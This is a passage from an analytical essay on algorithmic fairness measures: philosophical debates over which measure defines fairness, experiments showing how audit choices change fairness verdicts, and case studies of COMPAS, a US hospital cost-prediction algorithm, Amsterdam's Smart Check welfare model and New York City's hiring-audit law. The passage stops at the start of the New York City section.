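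The two groups of benefit claimants show what his requirement would demand. When the agency equalized positive predictive values and false negative rates, 80% of its flags were correct in both groups. That is enough to pass if only wrong flags matter, and Hinsch's article concentrates on those. But he says in a note that predictive values should always include the negative one, and on that the system fails. Of the people it did not flag, 80% were honest in group A and 95% in group B. One way to pass the full test is to leave group B as it was and flag 600 people in group A:

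| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overclaimed, flagged | 480 | 160 |
| Overclaimed, not flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Honest, flagged | 120 | 40 |
| Honest, not flagged | 380 | 760 |
| Flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Decisions not to flag that are correct | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 20% |

After the change, honest members of group A are almost five times as likely to be flagged as honest members of group B, up from four times. The agency would even need a more accurate system to make this change, because it would have to reduce its mistakes in group A from 200 to 140.

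Hinsch would treat this gap as a question of distributive justice, which he separates from procedural fairness. A procedure is fair if it has a legitimate purpose and treats people equally. Distributive justice requires that the burden on each person be proportionate, and that the burdens fit a just distribution across society. For example, a low credit rating may do much more damage to someone with a low income than to a well-paid professional, even if the rating is fair.

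This separation helps to locate a problem, because a society may need redistribution as well as better procedures, but it does not reduce the number of value judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unimportant whether we call a complaint one of "fairness" or "justice", and an honest claimant in group A would probably agree. The agency still has to decide whether a 24% chance of a wrongful flag is acceptable. Hinsch thinks philosophy cannot set a limit on such burdens, and leaves that to common sense and a fair political process.

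Hinsch's argument about knowledge is also open to question. He imagines an airline passenger who knows that he is not carrying a bomb, and therefore knows that the false positive rate is his own risk of a false alarm. The security staff do not know that he has no bomb, and Hinsch thinks they may act on what they have reason to believe. That seems right when they are deciding whether to search him. But an agency choosing a rule in advance can know that it will flag honest people in group A far more often, even without knowing who those people are. They can object to the rule, even if the official who later applies it has done nothing wrong.

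Hedden's coins are a further difficulty for Hinsch's measure. The positive predictive values in the two rooms are 75% and 60%, so if the program is fair, fairness does not require equal predictive values. Hinsch discounts unequal error rates because they can arise innocently from different base rates. But unequal predictive values can also arise innocently, from a different mix of easy and doubtful cases. He could adopt the reply that people are not coins, but that reply would defend equalized odds just as well as his own measure.

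Hinsch has a more practical concern, which he calls "fairness shopping". If regulators accept several measures, companies can choose whichever suits their business. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing one measure, even if none is uniquely right. But this argument would support prescribing a measure based on error rates equally well.

### Measures as evidence

Fleisher draws a different lesson from the counterexamples. He thinks that no measure is necessary or sufficient for fairness, but that violating one can be evidence of unfairness. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although the murderer might have worn gloves and an innocent person might have handled the weapon earlier. Hedden's conclusion also allows that violating a measure can be evidence of unfairness.

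Unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence of unfairness when fair systems rarely have them. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a system is as likely to be fair as unfair, and that 90% of unfair systems have unequal false positive rates. If the base rates differ, perhaps 60% of fair systems do too, so finding a gap raises her estimate that the system is unfair from 50% to only 60%. If the base rates are equal and the groups contain similar mixes of easy and doubtful cases, perhaps only 10% of fair systems have a gap, so finding one raises her estimate to 90%.

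Fleisher says an auditor who uses a measure in this way should first consider which moral principles apply and what is known about the social background, then ask what results a fair system would produce. A credit score that helps people judge whether they can repay a loan should be equally informative for everyone, so he would expect it to be calibrated. If the base rates differ, he would also expect unequal false positive rates, so finding them would not be evidence of unfairness. For decisions about jailing people before trial, he gives false positive rates more weight because of the harm a mistake does to the defendant. He accepts that the calibration of COMPAS is some evidence that it is fair, but thinks its unequal false positive rates could outweigh that evidence.

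Treating fairness measures as evidence also explains why improving a measure may not make decisions fairer. A court could equalize false positive rates by levelling down, raising the risk scores of white defendants without helping Black defendants. Fleisher calls this kind of change "news management" because it alters the evidence of unfairness but not its causes.

Some philosophers say that a measure can be necessary in one context and not in another. Loi and two colleagues propose that people with equal claims should have equal prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their socially important but morally arbitrary traits. This principle is much like Baumann and colleagues' formula, and it makes the right measure depend on what gives people a claim. In an example that Fleisher takes from Loi and colleagues' earlier work, a programme gives money to pupils who are likely to drop out of school,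 and fairness requires equal error rates across racial groups.

Fleisher keeps the programme but changes its aim to giving Black pupils extra help to redress past injustice. The error rates differ, but he still considers the programme fair. Loi and colleagues could reply that a new aim makes a new context, but Fleisher thinks this would be an ad hoc way to save the theory. Readers who oppose affirmative action will not accept his verdict, which he acknowledges is controversial.

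Fleisher's approach is demanding because an auditor must know what a fair result would look like before she can learn anything from a measure. Two auditors who disagree about how bad it is to jail someone unnecessarily could draw different conclusions from the same figures. They would still have to defend a value judgement, even though they would no longer be arguing about which measure defines fairness.

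### What a designer can learn from the cases

A single fair case that violates a measure shows that the measure is not necessary for fairness, but only if people agree that the case is fair, and they may not agree when the case is more realistic. Benjamin Eva describes an insurer that scores drivers only by credit rating, assigning a risk of 5% to those with good credit and 10% to those with bad credit. The true risk is 3.75% for young drivers, whatever their credit, while for older drivers it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. The scores are not calibrated by age, but Eva considers them fair to both age groups because the differences cancel out. Hu accepts the numbers but objects that young drivers with bad credit get twice the score of those with good credit, although they are no more dangerous.

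A measure that survives a thought experiment is not necessarily sufficient for fairness. In another of Eva's cases, which Fleisher also discusses, a bank scores applicants by postcode to avoid lending to Black people, most of whom live in poorer areas with more defaults. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, so the scores are calibrated by race. This is second-level discrimination, yet it satisfies calibration, the only measure that Hedden's coin example did not rule out.

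A designer who adopts calibration because of Hedden's coin example also accepts some of his judgements. Hedden asks whether a system is unfair to individuals because of their group, and sets aside unfairness to the groups themselves. He does not claim that a fair prediction makes the resulting decision fair, and he thinks a fair system's consequences are sometimes a good reason to change or abandon it. The designer still has to decide which groups to test, where to set the threshold and how much harm to accept.

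Calibration can conflict with the idea, which many people hold, that a fair system should ignore group membership. In a variation on his example, Hedden removes the labels and supposes that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. The only way to calibrate the scores within each room is then to base them on the room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration, but he allows that this may be a real dilemma. If the rooms were men and women and heads meant defaulting on a loan, a bank that wanted calibrated scores would have to give all men one score and all women another.

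## Computational experiments: one model, many fairness verdicts

A developer who has chosen equalized odds still has to decide which groups to compare, which people to test the model on and what to do about very small groups. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, to measure how much such decisions can matter. Researchers using this method list the plausible ways of carrying out an analysis and run all of them.

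Simson and colleagues built systems to predict whether people in the United States had public health insurance, such as Medicaid. They used census survey data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 a year. They listed nine decisions that go into building such a system, including the type of model, whether it may use race or sex, and where to set the threshold. Each decision had two to five options, which gave 61,440 combinations, and they built a system for every one.

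Their fairness measure was the equalized odds gap between racial groups, which is the larger of the gap in false positive rates and the gap in false negative rates. It ranges from 0, when the groups have the same error rates, to 1, when one type of error has a rate of 0% in one group and 100% in another.

The gap ranged from 0 to 1 across the 61,440 systems. The most important decision was how to divide the data into training and test sets, which few developers would think of as a fairness decision. It explained 37.5% of the variation in the gap by itself, and its interaction with the threshold explained another 31.3%. A system's accuracy correlated only weakly with its gap (0.19).

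### Twenty-eight tests of the same model

Simson and colleagues then left each model and its predictions alone and changed only the test. They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Groups to compare | White people against everyone else, or nine racial groups separately, using the largest gap between any two |
| Racial groups left out of the training data | Leave them out of the test as well, or put them back |
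| People to test on | Everyone, the largest area, the area with the largest share of the privileged group, Los Angeles, San Francisco, non-military people, or US citizens |

There are 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to combine these options. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest gaps from the 28 tests were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80% they covered the full range, so one test would have called the model completely fair and another completely unfair. (A fifth of the models had every racial group in their training data. For them the second choice made no difference, which left 14 distinct tests.)

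Simson and colleagues picked one model because its results varied by a median amount. It had a gap of 0.638 when they tested it on everyone and kept the nine groups separate, but a gap of 0 in other tests.

### How far tiny groups inflate the spread

The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data, and the two smallest together made up 0.33%. A test on 30,000 people in the same proportions would include about three members of the smallest group. If only one of them had public insurance, the group's false negative rate would be either 0% or 100%. The measure takes the largest gap among the 36 possible pairs of the nine groups, so that one person could determine the result.

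Suppose a model does no better than a coin toss, so both error rates are 50% in all nine groups. Seven groups are large, but the other two each have only two insured and two uninsured people in the test. The largest gap between any two groups in either error rate will be about 0.5 or more in 94% of tests, and it will equal 1 in 23% of them. If the developer instead compares white people with everyone else, the gap will be close to 0. She can therefore get very different results from a model that treats everyone alike.

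Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, had already shown that the largest gap across groups, like other common summaries, tends to overstate the real differences, especially when some groups are small. Resampling the data many times, the usual way to express uncertainty, did not fix this. When they simulated 100 groups that a model served equally well, the resulting 95% intervals for the variance between groups never included the true value, zero. Their correction brought the intervals close to the expected accuracy. In census data on income, differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups looked significant before the correction but not after.

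That correction applies to the variance, so it cannot directly correct the gaps in *One Model Many Scores*. Tiny groups probably account for much of the 94.51%, but the figure does not separate their effect from the effect of the other choices. Part of the spread may also reflect real differences in fairness. A model can treat groups evenly in San Francisco but unevenly in Los Angeles, and a developer who tests it only in San Francisco will miss the problem.

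Merging all minorities into one group avoids tiny groups, but it can hide real differences, just as separate comparisons by sex and by age hid the bank's treatment of young women. Simson and colleagues found that how people were grouped could consistently mask unequal treatment of minorities.

A newer experiment, Zhang and Chu's *Same Model, Different People* (2026), found much less variation. It kept the model, records, threshold and audit code the same and changed only how the computer did its arithmetic, for example how it rounded numbers before multiplying them. This flipped some individual decisions near the threshold but changed no verdict in the tests planned in advance.

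Zhang and Chu also tried the lower-precision settings that companies use to run models more cheaply, which can also change the model's weights. With one such setting, a large language model that predicted who was employed selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The difference between the shares of men and women selected fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, so the model met a limit of 0.05 that it had previously exceeded. Whenever one of these settings changed the verdict at the original threshold, the sampling interval included the limit. The first verdict was therefore already uncertain, which a report containing only "pass" or "fail" would not have shown.

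### Picking the group and picking the measure

Someone who wants a particular verdict can look for it by changing either the measure or the groups being compared. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, demonstrated both on data from a US survey of medical expenditure. They trained a model to predict how much health care patients would use, and compared its results for black and white people on 12 measures. Four indicated bias against white people and eight against black people. When they compared widowed people with everyone else, two measures indicated bias against the widowed and ten against the others.

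Comparing the eight with the four is a poor way to judge the model overall. Some of the measures overlap. The false positive rate and the true negative rate, for example, always add up to 100%, so a gap in one means a gap of the same size in the other. The list also includes the difference in base rates, which would be the same whatever the model predicted. And the count records only the direction of each gap, not its size. It does show that a company and its critics could use genuine figures from the same model to support opposite conclusions.

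More data would not settle that dispute. A million patients would make the estimate of each gap very precise, but the gaps could still point in opposite directions because they measure different things. Choosing which groups to compare is more of a statistical problem. An analyst could divide the people in the survey data by any of 134 yes-or-no attributes. Testing all of them would produce about seven significant gaps by chance at the usual 5% level, even if the model had no real gaps.

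A standard remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of attributes tested, which makes each test stricter and each confidence interval wider. Meding and Hagendorff did this for race:

| Measure | Gap in percentage points | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
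| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

After the correction, only the interval for demographic parity excludes zero. (The article's text gives the error rate instead, which does not match the intervals in its table.) The largest gap, in equal opportunity, is also the least certain, because it is calculated only from people who actually have the property being predicted.

Whether the correction is appropriate depends on how the auditor came to look at race. If she chose it beforehand because the law protects it, she has no reason to correct for 133 comparisons that did not interest her, and all three gaps are significant. If she searched through all 134 attributes for something to report, she should make the correction. A company could make an embarrassing gap look statistically insignificant by testing many irrelevant attributes and correcting for all of them, and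 its table would look the same as an honest auditor's.

Fairness measures seem to disagree on more than one data set. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports conflicting assessments of the same groups in two face recognition models at a range of thresholds.

The measure also affects who gets a loan if the bank builds it into the system. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, proved for a wide class of measures that the best compromises between a decision maker's goals and fairness set a separate threshold for each group on a person's chance of success. With some measures, the threshold can be an upper limit. Suppose a bank wants the share of borrowers who repay to be equal in two groups, and the share is higher in group X. It could lower group X's share by refusing that group's safest applicants and lending to riskier ones. This would improve fairness by the bank's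 measure, but the applicants refused for being too reliable would have good reason to complain.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Errors in the records distort some fairness measures more than others, so data quality matters when choosing a measure. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups, X and Y, and 50 in each group would repay. In each group, the bank approves 40 of the 50 who would repay and ten of the 50 who would default, so it treats the groups identically. Now suppose clerks wrongly recorded ten of group Y's good applicants as bad, effectively at random, and the bank had approved eight of those ten. In a separate case, clerks instead recorded ten of group X's bad applicants as good, and the bank had approved two of them.

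| | Accurate records, either group | Group Y, good applicants recorded as bad | Group X, bad applicants recorded as good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved, among all applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Approved, among those recorded as good | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Approved, among those recorded as bad | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Recorded as good, among those approved | 80% | 64% | 84% |

Neither error affects demographic parity, because it does not use the outcomes. The first error changes the approval rate among bad applicants but not among good ones, and the second does the reverse. Both errors change the last row. An auditor who did not know about the clerks could report a bias that the bank does not have.

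In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) proved that a similar pattern arises when firms train a system on faulty records while requiring it to satisfy a fairness measure. In the first case above, a bank that wanted equal approval rates among bad applicants would see rates of 30% in group Y and 20% in group X. To close this apparent gap, it might approve fewer people from group Y, whom the clerks had already treated badly. When Liao and Naghizadeh simulated such errors in credit score data, the real gap on this measure rose from under one percentage point to about four.

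Errors can harm people even when a fairness measure is still satisfied. Systems trained to satisfy demographic parity or equal approval rates among good applicants still did so under the first kind of error, but the thresholds rose for both groups, so fewer people got loans. The pattern also depends on the errors being random. If the clerks had misrecorded only the ten good applicants whom the bank refused, group Y's approval rate among recorded good applicants would have been 40 out of 40. If the errors are in the information used to make the prediction, such as income, none of these measures is generally robust to them.

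Liao and Naghizadeh propose using robustness alongside moral reasons to choose a measure, which seems sensible as long as robustness does not replace those reasons. A measure that ignores outcomes is unaffected by errors in recording them, but it also cannot show that a bank is approving the wrong people. To use robustness as a guide, an agency also needs to know the direction of the errors in its records.

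That matters for DWP's assessment of its advances model, which uses staff refusals to judge which flags were correct. Suppose the model flags 100 people in a group that it flags unusually often, and 60 of them are fraudulent. If staff refuse those 60 and wrongly refuse ten of the 40 honest claimants, the recorded share of correct flags is 70% instead of 60%. Harsher treatment by staff would then look like evidence that the model was right to flag the group so often.

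### Deliberate choices and defaults

A company could run all 28 tests, find that its model makes far more mistakes about one racial group, and publish only the test in which the gap disappears. This resembles second-level discrimination in Franke's typology, because the company chooses its standard to hide harm to a group and can then continue causing that harm. The match is imperfect because the company may only want to sell its software, not to exclude anyone.

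A developer who never considers the alternatives makes an arbitrary choice. Fairlearn, the software that Simson and colleagues used, compares every pair of groups by default and reports the largest gap. A developer who accepts that default has adopted a standard, perhaps without noticing. This default tends to make the model look worse, so an arbitrary choice does not always benefit the developer.

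The experiments show that people could make both kinds of choice, but not how often they do. The 94.51% is the share of models that somebody could misreport, although nobody had done so. Simson and colleagues based their options on common practices in published research, including dropping small groups, but such practices can be common for other reasons, such as privacy or convenience. Meding and Hagendorff use the COMPAS dispute as their main illustration and say they cannot assert that either side picked its measure dishonestly. People who build auditing tools do take the risk seriously. *FairTree* (2026), which introduces a new auditing tool, warns that users could obscure unfairness by reporting the tool's results selectively.

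### Possible safeguards

Meding and Hagendorff recommend that researchers choose their groups and measures before they analyse the data, justify the choice and, in the longer run, register it publicly. Medical and psychological researchers already do this to stop themselves from searching for a significant result. An agency that had registered equal false positive rates could not quietly switch to predictive values after seeing the figures. The decision diagrams and rules of thumb that Ferrara lists could help the agency choose a measure, but it would also have to choose which of them to follow.

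Prevention matters because selective reporting is hard to detect afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a company chooses among several true explanations of a decision (for example, that the applicant would have got the loan with a higher income). Ordinary variation between runs of the software often affected the quality of the explanations more than cherry-picking did, so auditors could not rely on quality scores to detect cherry-picking. The paper recommends reducing the undisclosed choices instead. It also notes that a company that discloses its exact settings may still have tried many others first.

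Registration also has this weakness, because a company that has already tested its model in private knows which measure will make it look fair. Even a plan made in good faith can omit a group that turns out to fare badly, so a good rule would let auditors run analyses outside the plan as long as they label those findings as exploratory.

Confidence intervals account for gaps that arise by chance in small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses one method for large groups and another for small ones, and reports a violation only if chance is an unlikely explanation. This would remove many of the extreme results that come from groups of two or three people.

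However, it could also hide real harm. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system refuses 90% of people overall, the test cannot detect a disadvantage to a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are refused. If each person has a 90% chance of refusal, the chance that all 35 are refused is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is just low enough to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. With a group of 20, the test could never detect the disadvantage, even if the system had been built to refuse all of them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) goes further and scores a gap as exactly zero whenever its interval includes zero. A reader who saw that score without the interval might think the auditor had found equal treatment, when she had only failed to find clear evidence of unequal treatment.

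An organisation can also deliberately widen the interval by testing fewer people. If it approves 80% of one group and 70% of another, a test on 100 people from each gives an interval for the gap of about −2 to 22 points, which includes zero. With 1,000 from each, the interval is about 6 to 14 points. A regulator that accepts "no significant gap" as a pass would therefore reward organisations for running small tests, unless it set a minimum sample size or a maximum width for the interval.

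The third proposal is to report every reasonable evaluation. Simson and colleagues want developers to publish the complete results of a multiverse analysis with the final system. This takes little extra work for a finished model, since it means running more tests on the same predictions. A reader who saw a gap of 0 alongside 27 other results would at least ask why the results differed.

Meding and Hagendorff are less sure about reporting every measure. The measures rest on different ideas of fairness, so a long list may contain contradictory results and fail to inform readers. A company could then cite the confusion as proof that fairness is just opinion. But they accept that a full list can reveal hidden moral assumptions, provided its authors explain why they discounted some of the results.

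Somebody also has to decide which evaluations are reasonable. Some of the 28 tests leave out whole racial groups, a practice that Simson and colleagues strongly discourage and included only to show its effect. A company could pad its list with 20 flattering tests and describe the two bad results as outliers. Zhang and Chu's protocol would make this harder. The auditor must declare the groups, weights and tests before scoring anyone, then report how far each verdict varies and its sampling uncertainty separately. But the results would still omit any group that nobody thought to declare.

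## Records of deployed systems: who chose the measure, and what followed

Experiments show how much discretion people have in choosing a fairness measure, but only records of deployed systems can show how they used it. Four cases are documented well enough to show who chose the measure, on what grounds, and who would have fared better under another: a risk score in American courts, a health care programme for very ill patients, a welfare check in Amsterdam and a hiring law in New York City.

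### COMPAS

Northpointe, a private company, sold COMPAS, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them with later criminal records and said the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts below. "Higher risk" means a medium or high score, and reoffending means a new arrest within two years.

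| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its criticism of COMPAS on error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 805 of 1,795 Black defendants higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. Northpointe defended the tool on its predictive value, since a higher-risk label was right about equally often for both races. Both sets of figures are correct, and both can be calculated from the same eight counts. The two measures conflict because the groups' base rates differ, as in the impossibility proofs.

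Northpointe and ProPublica each had a reason for their measure. According to ProPublica, Northpointe said the test served its customers well, and those customers were mainly judges, who want a label to mean the same thing for every defendant. ProPublica asked how the results looked to defendants, "particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals".

Both sides seem to have used approaches that predated the dispute. ProPublica copied its comparison from a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme, in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army found that another risk tool had wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of white people. Northpointe had published a study in 2009 that checked how often COMPAS ranked two randomly chosen defendants in the right order, which it did 69% of the time for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants. The study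 tested ranking rather than predictive value, but it shows that the company was already comparing accuracy by race.

Black defendants who did not reoffend had the most to gain from ProPublica's measure. If their false positive rate had matched that of white defendants, about 420 of them would have been labelled higher risk instead of 805. With the same tool, more Black reoffenders would also have been labelled low risk.

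Northpointe's defence also works less well when defendants are compared by sex rather than race. Women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended at a rate of 47.5%, and men with the same rating at 61.2%, so the rating overstated the women's risk relative to the men's. Northpointe's own kind of measure therefore supports a complaint, but the complaint is largely about Broward County, which did not use the separate version that Northpointe offered for women.

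ProPublica and Northpointe argued about error rates and predictive values, but neither disputed the target, a choice of standard that affected every defendant. A judge deciding whether to hold someone before trial needs to know whether he will come to court and keep out of trouble until then. But ProPublica tested the score against arrests over two years, because Northpointe had written in its guide that the score predicted these. COMPAS produces a separate score for failing to appear in court, which ProPublica did not analyse.

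A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that ProPublica's data set contained too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error rates barely change, so ProPublica's accusation largely stands. But the predictive value, which is the share of higher-risk labels that were right, depends on the reoffending rate. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, the predictive value falls from 61% to about 52%, making the label less reliable for judges than ProPublica's figures suggested.

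### The health care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial system that an American hospital used to pick patients for extra care. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's costs over the following year. This choice made some sense because insurers record costs for everyone they cover, and such programmes are supposed to save money by preventing emergencies.

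The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Under this standard, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

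Franke calls the case first-level arbitrariness. That label is most plausible if cost was simply an inaccurate instrument, like the pulse oximeter, but two of the findings suggest otherwise.

Black and white patients with the same score went on to incur roughly the same costs. The system therefore applied the developer's standard evenly, and an auditor who checked calibration against costs would have passed it. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with a standard the developer had not chosen.

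The repair was also different. Engineers can fix an oximeter with a better light source and still measure blood oxygen. Here, predicting cost more accurately would not have helped the Black patients. The developer had to change what the system predicted. When it worked with the researchers on a version that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. If a fault goes away only when someone picks a new target, it makes sense to say the fault lay in picking the old one. By that test, the case is second-level arbitrariness, since nothing suggests that the developer wanted to exclude anyone.

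The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* similarly distinguishes two senses of "arbitrary", taken from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. People may apply a scheme inconsistently, or they may apply it consistently without a good reason for using it. The chapter's example of the second is a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Although cost is a much better reason than shoe colour when the aim is to save money, it is a poor one when the aim is to help the sickest.

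A single decision can therefore belong to both levels. Choosing cost as the target applied a broad standard (give extra care to those who need it) and also set a narrower one. Most targets do both, because developers have to replace an idea like "need" with something they can measure. An investigator classifying such a case should look for where the organisation wrote down its aim, perhaps in a contract between the hospital and the developer.

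### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Officials in Amsterdam chose their fairness measure openly and gave reasons for it. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged those above 0.56. An investigator could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city gave its code and documents to journalists, who published two accounts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the figures, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

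The city measured the share of everyone in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. The false positive rate is instead a share of only those people in the group who did not merit investigation. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that groups should bear this burden equally. They rejected comparing the share of flags that were wrong in each group, because they thought this concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

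The first version of the model looked like this:

| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch applicants by the city's measure, and 70% worse off by the false positive rate. Dutch applicants were worse off by a third measure, the share of flags that were wrong.

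The gap between the two middle rows matters because the city could have met its own standard and still wrongly flagged innocent non-Dutch applicants more often than innocent Dutch ones. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data, but only 40% of the others, did not merit investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each whole group, the false positive rates would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for the others. The stricter measure, equal false positive rates, would have helped innocent non-Dutch applicants. The difference would be smaller in a population where few applications merit investigation. If 95% of one group and 90% of another did not merit investigation, wrongly flagging an equal share of each whole group would make one false positive rate only about 6% higher than the other.

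The choice may also have had a practical reason. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its developers, contains a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure, and one branch ends in the formula that Smart Check used. The handbook recommends this formula when little is known about the people whom a model did not flag, because it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. It is unclear whether the Smart Check team followed the handbook. Earlier in the tree, the handbook directs developers who do not trust the labels in their data to a different measure. The city admitted that its labels for "worth investigating" were open to subjective interpretation.

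The handbook's section on equalized odds mistakenly prints the formula for predictive value. An official who followed it would believe she had compared error rates, when she had actually calculated the measure that most often conflicts with them. Her choice of measure would be arbitrary at the second level, because a typing error would have determined it.

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had more basic objections and told the city in March 2022 to stop. According to the City of Amsterdam, the council objected to using age as a sign of risk, processing so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities, and the lack of democratic control. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. The city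 dropped age and some other variables but carried on.

No fairness measure would have resolved the Participation Council's objection, because every measure on the list depends on the city scoring its applicants. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that people should settle whether to use such a system before they discuss how evenly it treats groups, and warns that organisations can find it easy to equalize results without addressing that first question. Amsterdam did ask the Participation Council whether to use the system, but overrode its answer. Elected members of the city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

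### Correcting one gap and opening others

The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which is rare. They wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

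To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had merited investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western ones. Among the rest, it did the reverse. The model therefore learned from a record in which non-Western applicants looked less suspicious. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags.

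Other gaps grew, including the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and that gap also widened. The city had not checked parenthood. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics", but this covered only the characteristics the city had tested and the measure it had picked. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is a little too strong. The proofs show that equality on every measure at once is impossible, but a better model could still narrow several gaps together, which reweighting did not do.

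The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 on nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely than others, so the bias had reversed. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations rather than fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. In its own, more favourable summary, the city said that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

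The journalists' account of the system's performance deserves more weight than the city's, because they published the counts behind it and the city's summary gives none. But they depended on the city for those counts. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

The two accounts of bias may be closer than they look, because "bias reappeared" and "we could not tell" can both be fair descriptions of a small pilot. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so chance could have produced the gap. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative gap would be hard to attribute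 to chance.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. This was a new standard, since the team had set out to spread wrong flags evenly and to do better than the city's caseworkers. No selection method can give such certainty, and the caseworkers had never had to provide it. The city then went back to the caseworkers, whose mistakes, by its own analysis, fell more heavily on women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said the decision was "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet answered that the council had always said the old process discriminated too.

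There is still a case for the alderman's decision to stop. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who recommended stopping, had argued that the evidence of the model's usefulness was too weak to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. This view was reasonable whichever fairness measure one preferred, because the pilot had failed to reduce investigations.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Employers in New York City that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions cannot choose the fairness measure themselves. Local Law 144 requires them to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the software. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first anywhere to require such an audit.

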